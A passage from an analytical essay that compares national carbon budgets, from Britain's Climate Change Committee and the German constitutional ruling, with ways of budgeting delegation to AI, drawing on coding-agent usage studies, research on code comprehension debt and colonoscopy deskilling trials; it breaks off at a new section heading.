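None of these limits is a share of the global carbon budget. In the Climate Change Committee's *The Seventh Carbon Budget* (2025), the 535 Mt comes from a "Balanced Pathway" to net zero by 2050. The committee worked out how quickly people and companies could adopt electric cars, heat pumps, renewable power and other measures, then added up the emissions that would remain between 2038 and 2042. It compared the result with several definitions of a fair share only afterwards. Britain's planned cut by 2040 was towards the demanding end of the range for keeping warming well below 2 °C, but in the lower-middle of the range for 1.5 °C.

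The committee's chair, Nigel Topping, explained this order of work to members of Parliament in January 2026. According to the transcript in Beyond the Vote's *Committee oral evidence · 7 January 2026 · HC 1327* (2026), he described the committee's mandate as the path to net zero by 2050 and acknowledged that people dispute what counts as fair. He called emissions per person a good benchmark. He said Britain would emit 2.6 tonnes per person by 2035, the global average needed on a path consistent with the Paris Agreement.

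Britain compares less well on totals. Its fifth, sixth and seventh budgets together allow 3,225 Mt, while an equal share of the 130 Gt for its roughly 69 million people would be about 1,100 Mt from 2026 onwards. The comparison is rough because the British figure includes other gases, but they can't explain most of the gap. An equal share of the 1,050 Gt that gives even odds of staying below 2 °C would be about 8,800 Mt, far more than the three budgets allow.

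The committee still calls its pathway a credible contribution to the 1.5 °C goal, because British emissions would fall at least as fast as the world average in scenarios that meet the goal. Most of those scenarios assume that the world began cutting emissions in 2020. It did not, as the committee acknowledges, so the global budget is now much smaller while the British pathway is the same.

Separating the legal limit from the global estimate makes the law more stable. The estimate for 1.5 °C has fallen from 500 Gt to 130 Gt since 2020, and no British budget changed automatically as a result. Once the deadline for setting a budget has passed, ministers can amend it only with Parliament's approval, and only if the basis for the original decision has changed significantly. They cannot amend it after the budget period ends. The drawback is that the world could exceed the temperature limit even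 if Britain and every other country met all their budgets.

### What can move between periods

If ministers could move allowances freely between periods, only the total would matter, as in a pure cumulative budget. The Act restricts borrowing from the next period much more than carrying a surplus forward. Ministers may borrow up to 1 percent of the next period's budget, which is only about 17 Mt from the fifth budget for use in the fourth. They may carry forward all or part of a surplus after taking the committee's advice and consulting the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

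The third budget ended with a surplus of 391 Mt. Carrying all of it forward would have enlarged the fourth budget by 20 percent and allowed emissions to rise by around 15 percent, according to Carbon Brief's *UK emissions could rise by 15% if government uses surplus to weaken*. This could be defended on strictly cumulative grounds, since a tonne saved in 2020 and emitted in 2025 leaves the total unchanged. The Climate Change Committee's *Future emissions targets must not be loosened* (2024) gave two reasons for letting the surplus lapse. The committee had always recommended budgets on the assumption that surpluses would not be carried forward, so using this one would raise the total above what it had advised. Most of the surplus also came from outside events, notably the pandemic and a European Union decision about its emissions trading system. The government agreed and gave up the surplus,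 announcing the decision in *UK overachieves another carbon emissions target and rejects rollover*.

Anyone designing a budget for delegation would also have to decide whether unused allowances carry over. If a hospital delegates fewer decisions than expected because its software was out of service for a year, letting it delegate more the next year makes sense only if the harm depends on the total. But if staff lose a skill by going too long without practice, a year of heavy delegation could do damage that the previous year's extra practice does not offset.

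If Britain exceeds a budget, the minister has to explain why and propose ways to compensate in later periods. Courts can also intervene. At the hearing in January 2026, the Labour MP Julia Buckley recalled that the High Court had ruled a previous government's delivery plan unlawful.

### The German ruling on future freedom

In Germany, citizens used an estimate of the national carbon budget to challenge a climate law in court. The law, passed in December 2019, required a 55 percent cut in greenhouse gas emissions from 1990 levels by 2030. It set yearly emission limits through 2030 and left later limits to a government ordinance due in 2025. The complainants included German children and teenagers, people living on German islands, and residents of Bangladesh and Nepal.

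To compare the law with a temperature limit, the judges used an estimate from the German Advisory Council on the Environment, a panel of experts, that Germany could emit another 6.7 Gt of carbon dioxide from 2020. The council had aimed for a 67 percent chance of keeping warming below 1.75 °C and given Germany a share of the global budget equal to its 1.1 percent share of the world's population. Some complainants argued for a budget of about 3.5 Gt.

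The yearly amounts in the law added up to about 7 Gt of greenhouse gases by 2030, including a little over 6 Gt of carbon dioxide. By the council's estimate, less than 1 Gt would then remain, barely enough to cover 2031. The law's total also left out land use and Germany's share of international aviation and shipping.

The argument about freedom starts from the fact that almost everything people do still causes emissions, directly or indirectly. The German constitution protects people's freedom to drive to work, heat a home and run a business. It also obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life for future generations, a duty the legislature had made concrete by adopting the Paris temperature goal. As the budget shrinks, that duty weighs more heavily against activities that emit carbon dioxide, so the state will have to restrict them more severely.

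A law that allows large emissions today therefore already limits what people may do after 2030. The judges concluded that the legislature had to justify those later restrictions now, while it could still change course. They held that one generation may not use up large parts of the budget while doing relatively little to reduce emissions, if this leaves the next generation to make drastic cuts and suffer serious losses of freedom. The complainants called that prospect an "emergency stop".

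The court accepted that emissions would inevitably have to end, but was concerned about how much time people would have to prepare. If a government announces early that transport will have only a small allowance after a certain date, companies can develop alternatives and people can plan for it when they choose a job or a place to live. They may then lose little by the time the allowance shrinks. Without such notice, they would have fewer ways to live within the same limit.

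The court's reasoning depends on emissions being practically irreversible. The equivalent for delegation would be a society that hands over so many decisions to AI that the next generation could not take them back. If that generation could recover the lost abilities with a few years of training, today's delegation would burden them but would not use up their freedom in the court's sense.

### How the court handled an uncertain number

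The German government argued that the estimates were too uncertain to support any conclusions. The uncertainties were large. In 2018 the IPCC had put the global budget for a 67 percent chance of staying below 1.5 °C at 420 Gt, but the climate's response to emissions could change that by 400 Gt in either direction. Past warming and gases other than carbon dioxide could each change it by another 250 Gt either way, and thawing permafrost and wetlands could reduce it by up to 100 Gt.

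Germany's share of the global total was also open to dispute. The judges accepted that methods other than equal shares per person were possible and that the constitution did not prescribe one. But they did not accept that Germany could choose its contribution arbitrarily, or that it had no duty to act because nobody could calculate its exact share. The state also could not excuse itself on the grounds that Germany caused only 2 percent of global emissions. Every country depends on the others to act, so Germany had to avoid giving them a reason to do less.

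The uncertainty did prevent the court from striking down the yearly amounts up to 2030. The 6.7 Gt figure was too imprecise to serve as a legal limit, and by the council's own figures the law would not exceed the budget by 2030, though it would nearly exhaust it. The judges therefore could not find that the legislature had broken its duty to protect the climate.

The court also pointed out that the true budget could as easily be smaller than the estimate as larger. It held that where harm may be irreversible, the legislature has to take sufficiently reliable warnings into account even without certainty. It therefore found the law unconstitutional in a narrower respect, for not planning adequately for the period after 2030. The court gave the legislature until the end of 2022 to correct this and left the existing amounts in force. It also required parliament to set the main emission limits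 itself, because approving a government ordinance would not give the public the same chance to follow and debate the decision.

Buser (2022) considers the ruling progressive on fairness between generations but finds what it ordered rather limited, and attributes this to uncertainty about the national budget. The budget estimate was good enough to show that Germany needed a plan, but not to determine how many tonnes the plan should allow.

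## Coding agents and the code they leave behind

Governments can argue about how to divide a carbon budget because they agree on what a tonne is, but delegation to AI has no agreed unit. Some of the most detailed attempts to count delegated decisions come from programming, where many people now work through coding agents, AI systems that edit files, run commands and test the results. These agents record each step, so researchers can count the steps.

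### Counting who decides

Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, studied how people divide decisions with its coding agent, Claude Code, in *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). The study covers about 400,000 sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. It separated planning decisions, such as choosing an approach or settling what counts as finished, from execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write. On average, users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions and 20 percent of the execution decisions.

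These figures are shares, but a budget needs a total, and the total depends on how finely the classifier divides the work. In a session with 10 planning decisions and 40 execution decisions, Claude would make 3 + 32 = 35 of them at the average shares. If the classifier split the same execution work into 90 decisions, Claude's count would be 3 + 72 = 75. The measured amount of delegation would more than double, even though the work was the same.

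Actions are easier to count than decisions because the software logs them. In a typical session, the user writes about four prompts, and each prompt sets off about ten actions, such as reading a file or running a test. A regulator could therefore count the same session as one handover, as four (one per prompt) or as about forty (one per action). Actions per prompt rise with expertise, from about five for novices to twelve for experts. Expertise here means knowing the task rather than knowing how to program. A cap on actions would restrict experts most, although their sessions are about twice as likely as novices' to end in a success that Anthropic could verify.

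The attributions are hard to check. Anthropic compared some of the classifier's other labels with automatic records, and more than 90 percent of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code did contain code changes. But no automatic record shows whose idea something was, and many sessions are too long and complex for human readers to judge reliably. The study also leaves out non-interactive use, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. People presumably make fewer of the decisions there, so the published shares probably understate how much they delegate.

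### More delegation and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code works in each turn before it stops or someone stops it. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The median stayed at around 45 seconds. After mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter while the number of users was doubling.

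People also delegate more as they gain experience. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve every action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and this share rises to over 40 percent by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer users.

The two trends are compatible because someone who approves each step can stop a mistake by refusing the next step, while someone who lets the agent run has to interrupt it. Judging by approvals alone, we would conclude that the second person has given up control, and judging by interruptions alone, that she supervises more closely than a beginner. Neither count measures how carefully she watches the turns she doesn't interrupt. Interruptions can also become rarer because the agent has improved. Among Anthropic's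 staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

### Decisions of unequal weight

Even a perfect count of an agent's decisions would give trivial and serious ones equal weight. Suppose a shop owner asks an agent for a program that calculates refunds. The agent names a variable "amount" instead of "total", and it decides that the program is finished once it works for goods sold at full price. Each counts as one decision, but no customer will notice the variable name, while everyone who returns something bought in a sale may get the wrong refund.

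Separating planning from execution would help in this example, but execution decisions also vary a great deal. An agent that clears out a database may have to choose between archiving old customer records and deleting them. A regulator might weight decisions by whether anyone can undo them. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of actions were irreversible in a sample of almost a million taken by agents that other companies had built on Claude. Nearly all other actions would then barely count against the budget, so the weighting would miss the combined effect of many small handovers, which a cumulative budget is supposed to limit.

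### How long the code lasts

A coding agent may make a decision in a second, but the resulting code can stay in use for years. The amount of such code is growing quickly. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) cites Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who said in April 2026 that AI generated 75 percent of the company's new code, up from 50 percent the previous autumn. Engineers still approved the AI-generated code.

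Gurov (2026), in *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, traced 32.5 million lines in 120 software projects and estimated that half of all lines are deleted within 3.0 years. The estimate would have been 1.3 years if moved and edited lines had counted as deleted. If lines disappeared at a constant rate, about 79 percent would survive each year, and if new code were added at a steady pace, the total would level off at a little less than five years' output. This is only a rough guide, because the real rate varies with the line's age and the project. Still, the average line of code seems to last less time than methane stays in the atmosphere.

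Agents' code seems to last at least as long as people's code. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) examined 648,959 lines in 215 open-source projects to test the suspicion that projects accept agents' code quickly and rewrite it soon afterwards. The lines came from pull requests, the batches of changes that programmers or agents submit for a project to accept. When each pull request counted equally, the rate of modification was 17 percent lower for agents' code than for people's code in the same projects. When each line counted equally, a few enormous pull requests dominated the result, and the difference was not statistically significant.

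### Code that nobody understands

Old code becomes a problem when somebody has to change it and nobody knows how it works. Programmers call this lack of understanding cognitive debt or comprehension debt, by analogy with technical debt, an older term for shortcuts in code that make later work harder. Storey (2026) helped popularize the term "cognitive debt" with a blog post in February.

*Comprehension Debt* (Osmani, 2026) defines the debt as the gap between how much code exists and how much of it any human understands. On this definition, every line that nobody understands adds to the debt. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the gap between what a person or team understands and what they need to understand for present or future work. A thousand unread lines in a prototype that the team will soon discard add almost nothing to this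 gap, while twenty unread lines in a payment system could add a lot. The second definition is closer to the harm, but it makes the debt harder to count because someone has to guess what work will be needed.

Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 sources, mostly articles by working programmers. Many describe a debt that builds up unnoticed because the code runs and the tests pass. It becomes apparent when someone has to explain the code, change it or repair a failure. One writer says a ten-minute repair can become a four-hour investigation when nobody understands the system. Others describe engineers avoiding parts of a system they no longer trust. The review collects programmers' experiences and worries but does not estimate how common they are.

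### Testing what programmers understand

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) gave 35 students, academics and professional developers three small programming tasks. Each participant solved one alone and one with an AI chatbot, and only read the description of the third. The experimenters then planted errors in the participants' two solutions and in a ready-made solution to the third, and asked the participants to find them.

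| | Code written alone | Code written with AI | Code never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to write it | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | |
| Share of planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent looking for errors | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |

Participants understood AI-assisted code less well than their own, but much better than a stranger's. The AI saved them about ten minutes of writing, but they spent an extra half minute searching the code and missed a few more errors. On that evidence, the lost understanding takes little time to recover. However, each task was to write a single function, and some participants expected the gap in understanding to widen in larger programs.

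A larger task did produce a larger gap. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web version of a game similar to noughts and crosses. Some had an agent that edited their code directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but scored far lower on questions about what their code contained and how it worked.

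All the students then had to add features without the agent. Those who had used it earlier did slightly better overall, because they started from more complete programs. But among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse. Because the agent's good work partly hid this loss of understanding, someone who judged the students only by their finished programs would not have noticed it.

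Neither experiment shows how long the gap lasts, since both tested people soon after they had written the code. People also forget code they wrote themselves, and if a programmer remembers little of a function after two years whether she or an agent wrote it, the extra debt from using AI disappears over time. Finding out would require repeating the tests months later. The experiments also used less capable models than those available now. Better models make fewer mistakes, so not understanding their code does less harm, but people also have fewer reasons to look at it.

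### Looking for the debt in real projects

Researchers who study real projects can follow code for longer, but they mostly measure its quality rather than how well anyone understands it. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with 1,380 similar projects that did not. In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines as they otherwise would have. That gain disappeared after two months, but the code remained about 41 percent more complex, and automatic checkers continued to give about 30 percent more warnings. Both increases slowed later work. The added complexity and warnings behaved like a stock, because they remained after the burst of activity ended.

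Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, ran automatic checkers on the code before and after 302,600 changes by AI assistants in 6,299 projects, then checked whether the problems introduced by those changes remained in the latest version of each project. Of the problems they could trace, 22.7 percent remained, more than 100,000 in all. The share varied little with age, at 22.8 percent for problems introduced more than nine months earlier and 21.3 percent for those less than three months old. If projects repaired problems at a steady rate, a much smaller share of the older ones should have survived. Projects seem to fix most problems quickly and leave the rest, though the older and newer problems may differ in other ways.

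The same assistants also removed 439,817 "code smells", minor flaws that make code harder to maintain, and introduced 432,748, a small net improvement. But they introduced about three security problems for every two they fixed. A budget that counted only the flaws AI adds would therefore exaggerate the damage from code smells, the most common kind of problem.

It is not yet known whether technical debt grows faster when agents do the work. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned study in which agents will redo repairs that people made before 2021, and the researchers will compare how the two versions of each project develop. They have not published any results.

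A file's change history is also an unreliable guide to how well programmers understand its code. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) compares 508 files created by agents with 508 created by people. The agents' files had 1,543 later changes and the people's files had 1,695. The agents may have written code that needed less work, or programmers may have avoided code they didn't understand.

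Companies used to estimate roughly who understood a piece of code by looking up who had written it. One such measure, the truck factor, is the smallest number of developers whose departure would cripple a project. *The Substrate Collapse* (Wheeler, 2026) argues that AI has made these measures meaningless, because when a programmer accepts an agent's code, the record looks the same whether she studied every line or none. Adjusting the formula can't fix this, since the record doesn't include how closely she read the code. Researchers can test how well one person understands a piece of code, but according to Wheeler they have no instrument for measuring a team's understanding of a whole system.

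A company could still pick files at random every few months and ask whether anyone on the staff can explain them. One of the programmers in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues recommends a similar quarterly audit of the files that change most often. This would give a usable estimate for one company, but it would take up working time, and a regulator could not calculate the estimate from the agents' logs.

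### Whether people can repay it

Unread code is easier to deal with than emitted carbon dioxide, because someone can still read it. Storey proposes that at least one person on the team should fully understand each change that AI makes. Tavantzis and colleagues report another programmer's rule of never generating more code than one can review in a sitting. Many projects fall far short of these standards. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites a finding that 61.4 percent of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review.

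A quick review of an agent's code may not help people understand it much. The students in the experiment by Balepur and colleagues could inspect each of the agent's edits and read its summaries, and they still understood less than those who wrote the code. Those who accepted edits automatically tended to understand least. In *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), a survey of 33 students who had built software with agents, how much of the agent's code students had read correlated only modestly with how well they said they knew it.

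Suppose agents write 100,000 lines of code a year for a company whose programmers have time to study only 60,000. The other 40,000 join the stock of code that nobody understands. If about 21 percent of that stock disappears each year as the company deletes old code, it levels off at about 194,000 lines. If the company then stopped accepting agents' code and its programmers kept studying 60,000 lines a year, they would clear the backlog during the third year. This assumes that they remember what they have studied and don't leave, so the real figures would be worse. But the company could prevent the backlog by accepting only as much code each year as its programmers can study. With that yearly limit, it wouldn't need to keep a lifetime total.

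Rewriting is another way to reduce the stock, and agents have made it easy. A team that can't follow a module can ask an agent to write a new one, but if nobody studies the replacement, the team still has a module it doesn't understand. Some of the programmers whose accounts Tavantzis and colleagues collected therefore recommend that people do part of the work themselves, for instance by restructuring the code or by retyping a complicated algorithm in pairs and discussing it as they go.

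Rewriting a program requires knowing what it is for. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) uses a separate term, intent debt, for the loss of the goals and reasons behind a system. For example, a pensions ministry might find that its software treats people who worked abroad before 1990 differently from everyone else. An engineer or an agent can work out from the code what the rule does, but if nobody wrote down the reason for it, they can't tell whether it came from a statute, a court case or a mistake. Missing reasons are probably the hardest to fix of the problems that coding agents leave behind, but reasons are relatively easy to preserve if people record them when they make the decision.

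Better AI could shrink the debt in two ways. It could explain old code to people, which would make past debt easier to reduce. Programmers already use AI to explain code and to quiz them, though some warn that a model may invent a convincing reason for a choice when it lacks the real one. AI could also maintain the code, so that people need to understand less of it. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) describes teams that can no longer follow their code and hand the repairs back to AI, an approach it lists as 53.9 percent effective.

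Agents were already doing much of this repair work in 2025. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that 3.7 percent of agents' accepted pull requests needed a fix within 30 days, compared with 2.3 percent of people's. When an agent's work needed fixing, the same agent fixed it about 70 percent of the time and a person did 27 percent of the time. People did more of the general upkeep, making 83 percent of the later changes to the sample of 508 files that agents had created.

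Agents that reliably repair their own work reduce the harm from faulty software, even if nobody reads the code. But they may also make it harder for people to take the work back, because a company whose agents fix everything has little reason to pay people to understand the code. Tavantzis and colleagues suggest that this loss of understanding could reinforce itself, as programmers who don't understand their system come to rely on AI for decisions they can't check. Nobody has yet tested whether this happens. If it does, early delegation makes later delegation more likely, and a running total of delegation would not be enough to predict the outcome. A company's software could then work for years until its AI supplier raised the price or withdrew the product, and the company found that none of its own staff could take over.

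## Doctors' skill after working with AI in colonoscopy

A person who has lost a skill can regain it only through practice, if at all, whereas a company that no longer understands its software can at least pay someone to read the code. Lost skill is therefore another candidate stock, and the question is whether it grows each time someone works with AI. Medicine has better evidence on this than programming because clinics already record how well doctors perform, and some doctors do the same procedure with AI one day and without it the next.

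Most of that evidence comes from colonoscopy. A doctor guides a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then slowly withdraws it while looking for polyps, small growths on the lining. Some polyps, known as adenomas, can turn into cancer, so the doctor removes those she finds. Computer-aided detection software analyses the video live and marks anything that looks like a polyp. The doctor still decides what to remove, and she hands over only part of the searching. Assisted colonoscopies are much easier to count than a coding agent's decisions.

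The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. But the rate also depends on who the patients are. In the Polish study described below, doctors found adenomas in 36 percent of patients aged 60 or over and in 15 percent of younger patients.

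Detection software usually raises the adenoma detection rate in trials. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a combined analysis of 44 randomized trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 percent of patients with the software and 36.7 percent without it. Those figures don't show how well doctors detect adenomas on their own once they are used to the software.

### Unassisted work while AI is in use

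*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined the records of four Polish clinics that introduced detection software at the end of 2021. The software then came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after. They excluded the first 100 procedures at each clinic, when the doctors were still getting used to the software. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, and they had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

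The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent) before working with AI, and in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) afterwards. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its size is very uncertain. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made almost no difference.

However, other things changed besides the software. In January 2022 Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme, and the clinics used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may not have been busier overall, but the new patients may have differed from the earlier ones in ways that age and sex don't capture. The records also didn't include how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, and a doctor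 who hurries will miss adenomas without having lost any skill.

The results with AI switched on raise the same doubt. In those three months the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of the 734 patients they examined with the software, no better than the 28.4 percent they had found earlier without it. Their skill may have dropped, with the software making up only part of the loss, or fewer of the new patients may have had adenomas.

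The fall also varied widely between clinics. Two clinics started with detection rates of 29 and 40 percent and dropped by 8 and 12 points, while the other two started at 22 and 23 percent and dropped by about 1 and 4. Some of this is probably regression to the mean, as Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge. A clinic that has had an unusually good three months will tend to do worse in the next three, even if nothing else changes. The rate fell by 15 points among the five women doctors and by 3 among the fourteen men, a difference that is hard to explain as an effect of the software.

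If the effect is real, it may reflect a change in attention more than in ability. A doctor with 28 years' experience is unlikely to forget in three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the software become less focused and less motivated without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less across the screen while the software was on. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats the Polish result as a signal that needs testing, since it comes from a single before-and-after comparison.

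Unassisted detection did not decline over a longer period in Japan. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at one centre from 2021 to 2023. Half the examination rooms had the AI software, and the centre divided patients equally between rooms with and without it. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. They tracked performance with a cumulative sum, a running score that rises or falls after each procedure depending on whether the doctor found an adenoma. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25 percent of patients before AI was introduced sustained a higher rate when working without it. Those who had started below 25 percent showed no significant change.

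Okumura and colleagues had no comparison group that never used AI, so they could have missed a loss of skill that three years of ordinary learning made up for. A short dip in the first few months, like the one in Poland, might also be hard to see in a three-year trend. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), a favourable editorial, notes that the study covered one centre, did not include beginners, and had developers of the software on the research team.

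### A dispute about what the detection rate measures

In their journal letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) drew a less reassuring conclusion from the Japanese data. Doctors working without AI had found more of the growths that matter most, including larger adenomas and invasive cancers. Henry and East suggested that the software distracts doctors with tiny polyps, most of which are harmless.

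In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Japanese team answered that there were few cancers to compare, 31 without AI and 16 with it. The cancers averaged about two centimetres across, so the software would have made little difference to whether doctors saw them. The team thought it more likely that the two patient groups differed in a way the matching had missed, and advised caution about both interpretations.

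The reply is more convincing about high-grade adenomas, the ones closest to becoming cancer. Doctors found 79 without AI and 72 with it, or 3.4 and 3.1 per 100 patients in groups of 2,356. The reply gives 4.6 and 3.0 percent, a much wider gap, apparently because these aren't percentages of patients. For cancers, one group's rate is nearly double the other's when counted per patient, and more than double by the reply's percentages.

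The letter concerns what doctors overlook while AI is on, rather than what they lose when it is off, but it exposes a weakness in the measure all these researchers use. The detection rate is a proxy for preventing cancer, and software can raise it by finding many tiny adenomas without preventing much cancer. A fall in the rate may likewise exaggerate the harm. The Polish doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy after AI arrived as before (0.063 and 0.062), although these were so rare that the study could have missed a change of nearly half.

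### After the software is gone

To test whether lost skill returns, researchers have to take the AI away. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that did this at three Norwegian clinics between 2021 and 2025. Thirteen doctors worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. Seven had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and six had done more. Yuichi Mori co-wrote both the Polish and the Norwegian papers, so the two results do not come from rival research groups.

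The Norwegian measure was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% (216 of 678) | 39.5% (257 of 651) | 36.3% (173 of 476) |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% (304 of 1,075) | 26.7% (291 of 1,088) | 27.2% (284 of 1,045) |
| All 13 | 29.7% | 31.5% | 30.0% |

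The software helped the less experienced doctors while it was on. Their unassisted rate also seems to have risen by four points, but their patients in the last phase were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease. After adjustment, the first and last phases were about equal. The experienced doctors' rate hardly changed across the phases. Of the 13 doctors, six did worse after AI than before, five did better and two stayed the same.

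Neither group was large enough to rule out a modest loss. For the experienced doctors, the results fit anything from a lasting fall of about five points to a rise of about two. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. With all 13 doctors combined, a lasting fall of more than about four points looks unlikely.

The trial could still have missed some loss of skill. Doctors who had become worse at spotting polyps under 5 millimetres would have shown no change on this measure, and these may be the polyps the Polish doctors overlooked. The experienced doctors also averaged 174 colonoscopies each in the last phase, so a dip in the first few dozen would have had little effect on the average.

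The three designs differ in almost every respect:

| | Poland | Japan | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | No beginners | 7 less experienced, 6 experienced |
| Colonoscopies analysed | 1,443, all unassisted | 4,712, half with AI | 5,013, about a third with AI |
| What counts as a find | An adenoma or cancer | An adenoma | A polyp of at least 5 mm, by the doctor's estimate |
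| When doctors worked unassisted | Before AI, then alongside it for 3 months | Alongside AI for 3 years | Before AI and after its removal |
| Change in unassisted detection | Down 6 points | No decline | No significant change |

Pedersen and colleagues think the timing may explain why their result differs from the Polish one. When the Polish doctors did their unassisted colonoscopies, they were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. A loss of skill that fades once doctors stop using AI would fit both results. It fits the Japanese result less well, because those doctors also alternated between working with and without AI.

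Nobody has yet observed doctors' skill recovering after they stop using AI. The Norwegian trial has no unassisted results from the phase when doctors used AI, so their skill may have fallen and recovered, or never fallen. The experienced doctors may have paid the software little attention. It did not raise their detection rate, and some doctors found its sound signal disturbing. A better trial would measure unassisted detection before, during and after a period with AI, and compare the results with those of doctors who never had the software.

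### Whether the loss adds up

For a cumulative budget to work, each assisted colonoscopy would have to remove roughly the same amount of skill. The Polish fall cannot have continued at that pace. At six points every three months, the doctors would have stopped finding any adenomas after

$$\frac{28.4}{6.0} \times 3 \approx 14 \text{ months}$$

A constant percentage loss is hardly more believable. The Polish detection rate fell by about 21 percent of its starting level. If it kept falling by 21 percent every three months, it would be under 2 percent after three years. The Japanese doctors showed no decline over the same length of time.

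Counting procedures instead of months leads to the same conclusion. The 19 Polish doctors did 734 assisted colonoscopies, about 39 each. Including the 400 procedures that the researchers left out could raise this to at most about 60. The loss would then be between 0.10 and 0.15 points per assisted colonoscopy. The experienced Norwegian doctors averaged 181 each, so at the Polish rate they should have lost between 18 and 28 points, but they lost about one. Some of the difference could be recovery after the AI was removed, but even then the total number of assisted procedures is a poor guide to how much skill a doctor has left.

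If AI does lower unassisted detection, a quick drop to a new level is more plausible than a steady decline. The level would depend on how much a doctor has relied on AI recently, much as the warming from methane depends on recent emissions. For example, if every three months doctors lost six points but regained half of any existing deficit, the deficit would never exceed 12 points, however many procedures they did.

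### People who are still learning

Assisted procedures may improve some doctors' skill and weaken others'. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six newly trained doctors, three of whom had learned with AI. In their first 1,000 unassisted colonoscopies each, the doctors trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5 percent of patients, compared with 30.3 percent for the others. The AI-trained doctors also took about a minute longer to withdraw the camera, perhaps because frequent alerts during training had taught them to look more carefully. Although the study covered 6,000 patients, each group had only three doctors, so the difference may reflect the individual doctors rather than their training. But if the training did cause it, a cap on assisted colonoscopies would take a useful teaching tool away from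 trainees.

Researchers have found mixed effects on learners in other fields too. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) distinguishes people using a skill they already have from people still forming one. Among the trials Fan summarizes, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave an AI assistant to some of their 211 participants, who later scored higher on a test taken without it and kept most of the gain after a week. But in Barcaui's (2025) trial of 120 participants, those who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than the others on a surprise test 45 days later.

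Performance can also drop too quickly for forgetting to explain it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three randomized trials with 1,222 people. In the largest, people worked through 11 fraction problems with or without a chatbot, then did three more on their own. Those who had used the chatbot solved 71 percent of the last three, compared with 77 percent for the others. In a similar trial with reading questions, the chatbot group scored 76 percent and skipped 8 percent of the questions, while the others scored 89 percent and skipped 1 percent.

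Each session lasted about 15 minutes. Liu and colleagues think that people came to expect instant answers and were less willing to work at a problem, which resembles the loss of attention suspected in the Polish doctors. In the fractions trial, participants who asked for hints did about as well afterwards as those who had no AI, while those who asked for answers did worse. However, people chose how to use the chatbot. They also took the final test straight away, so the trials cannot show whether the effect lasts until the next day or grows with repeated use.

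### A lifetime cap or regular practice

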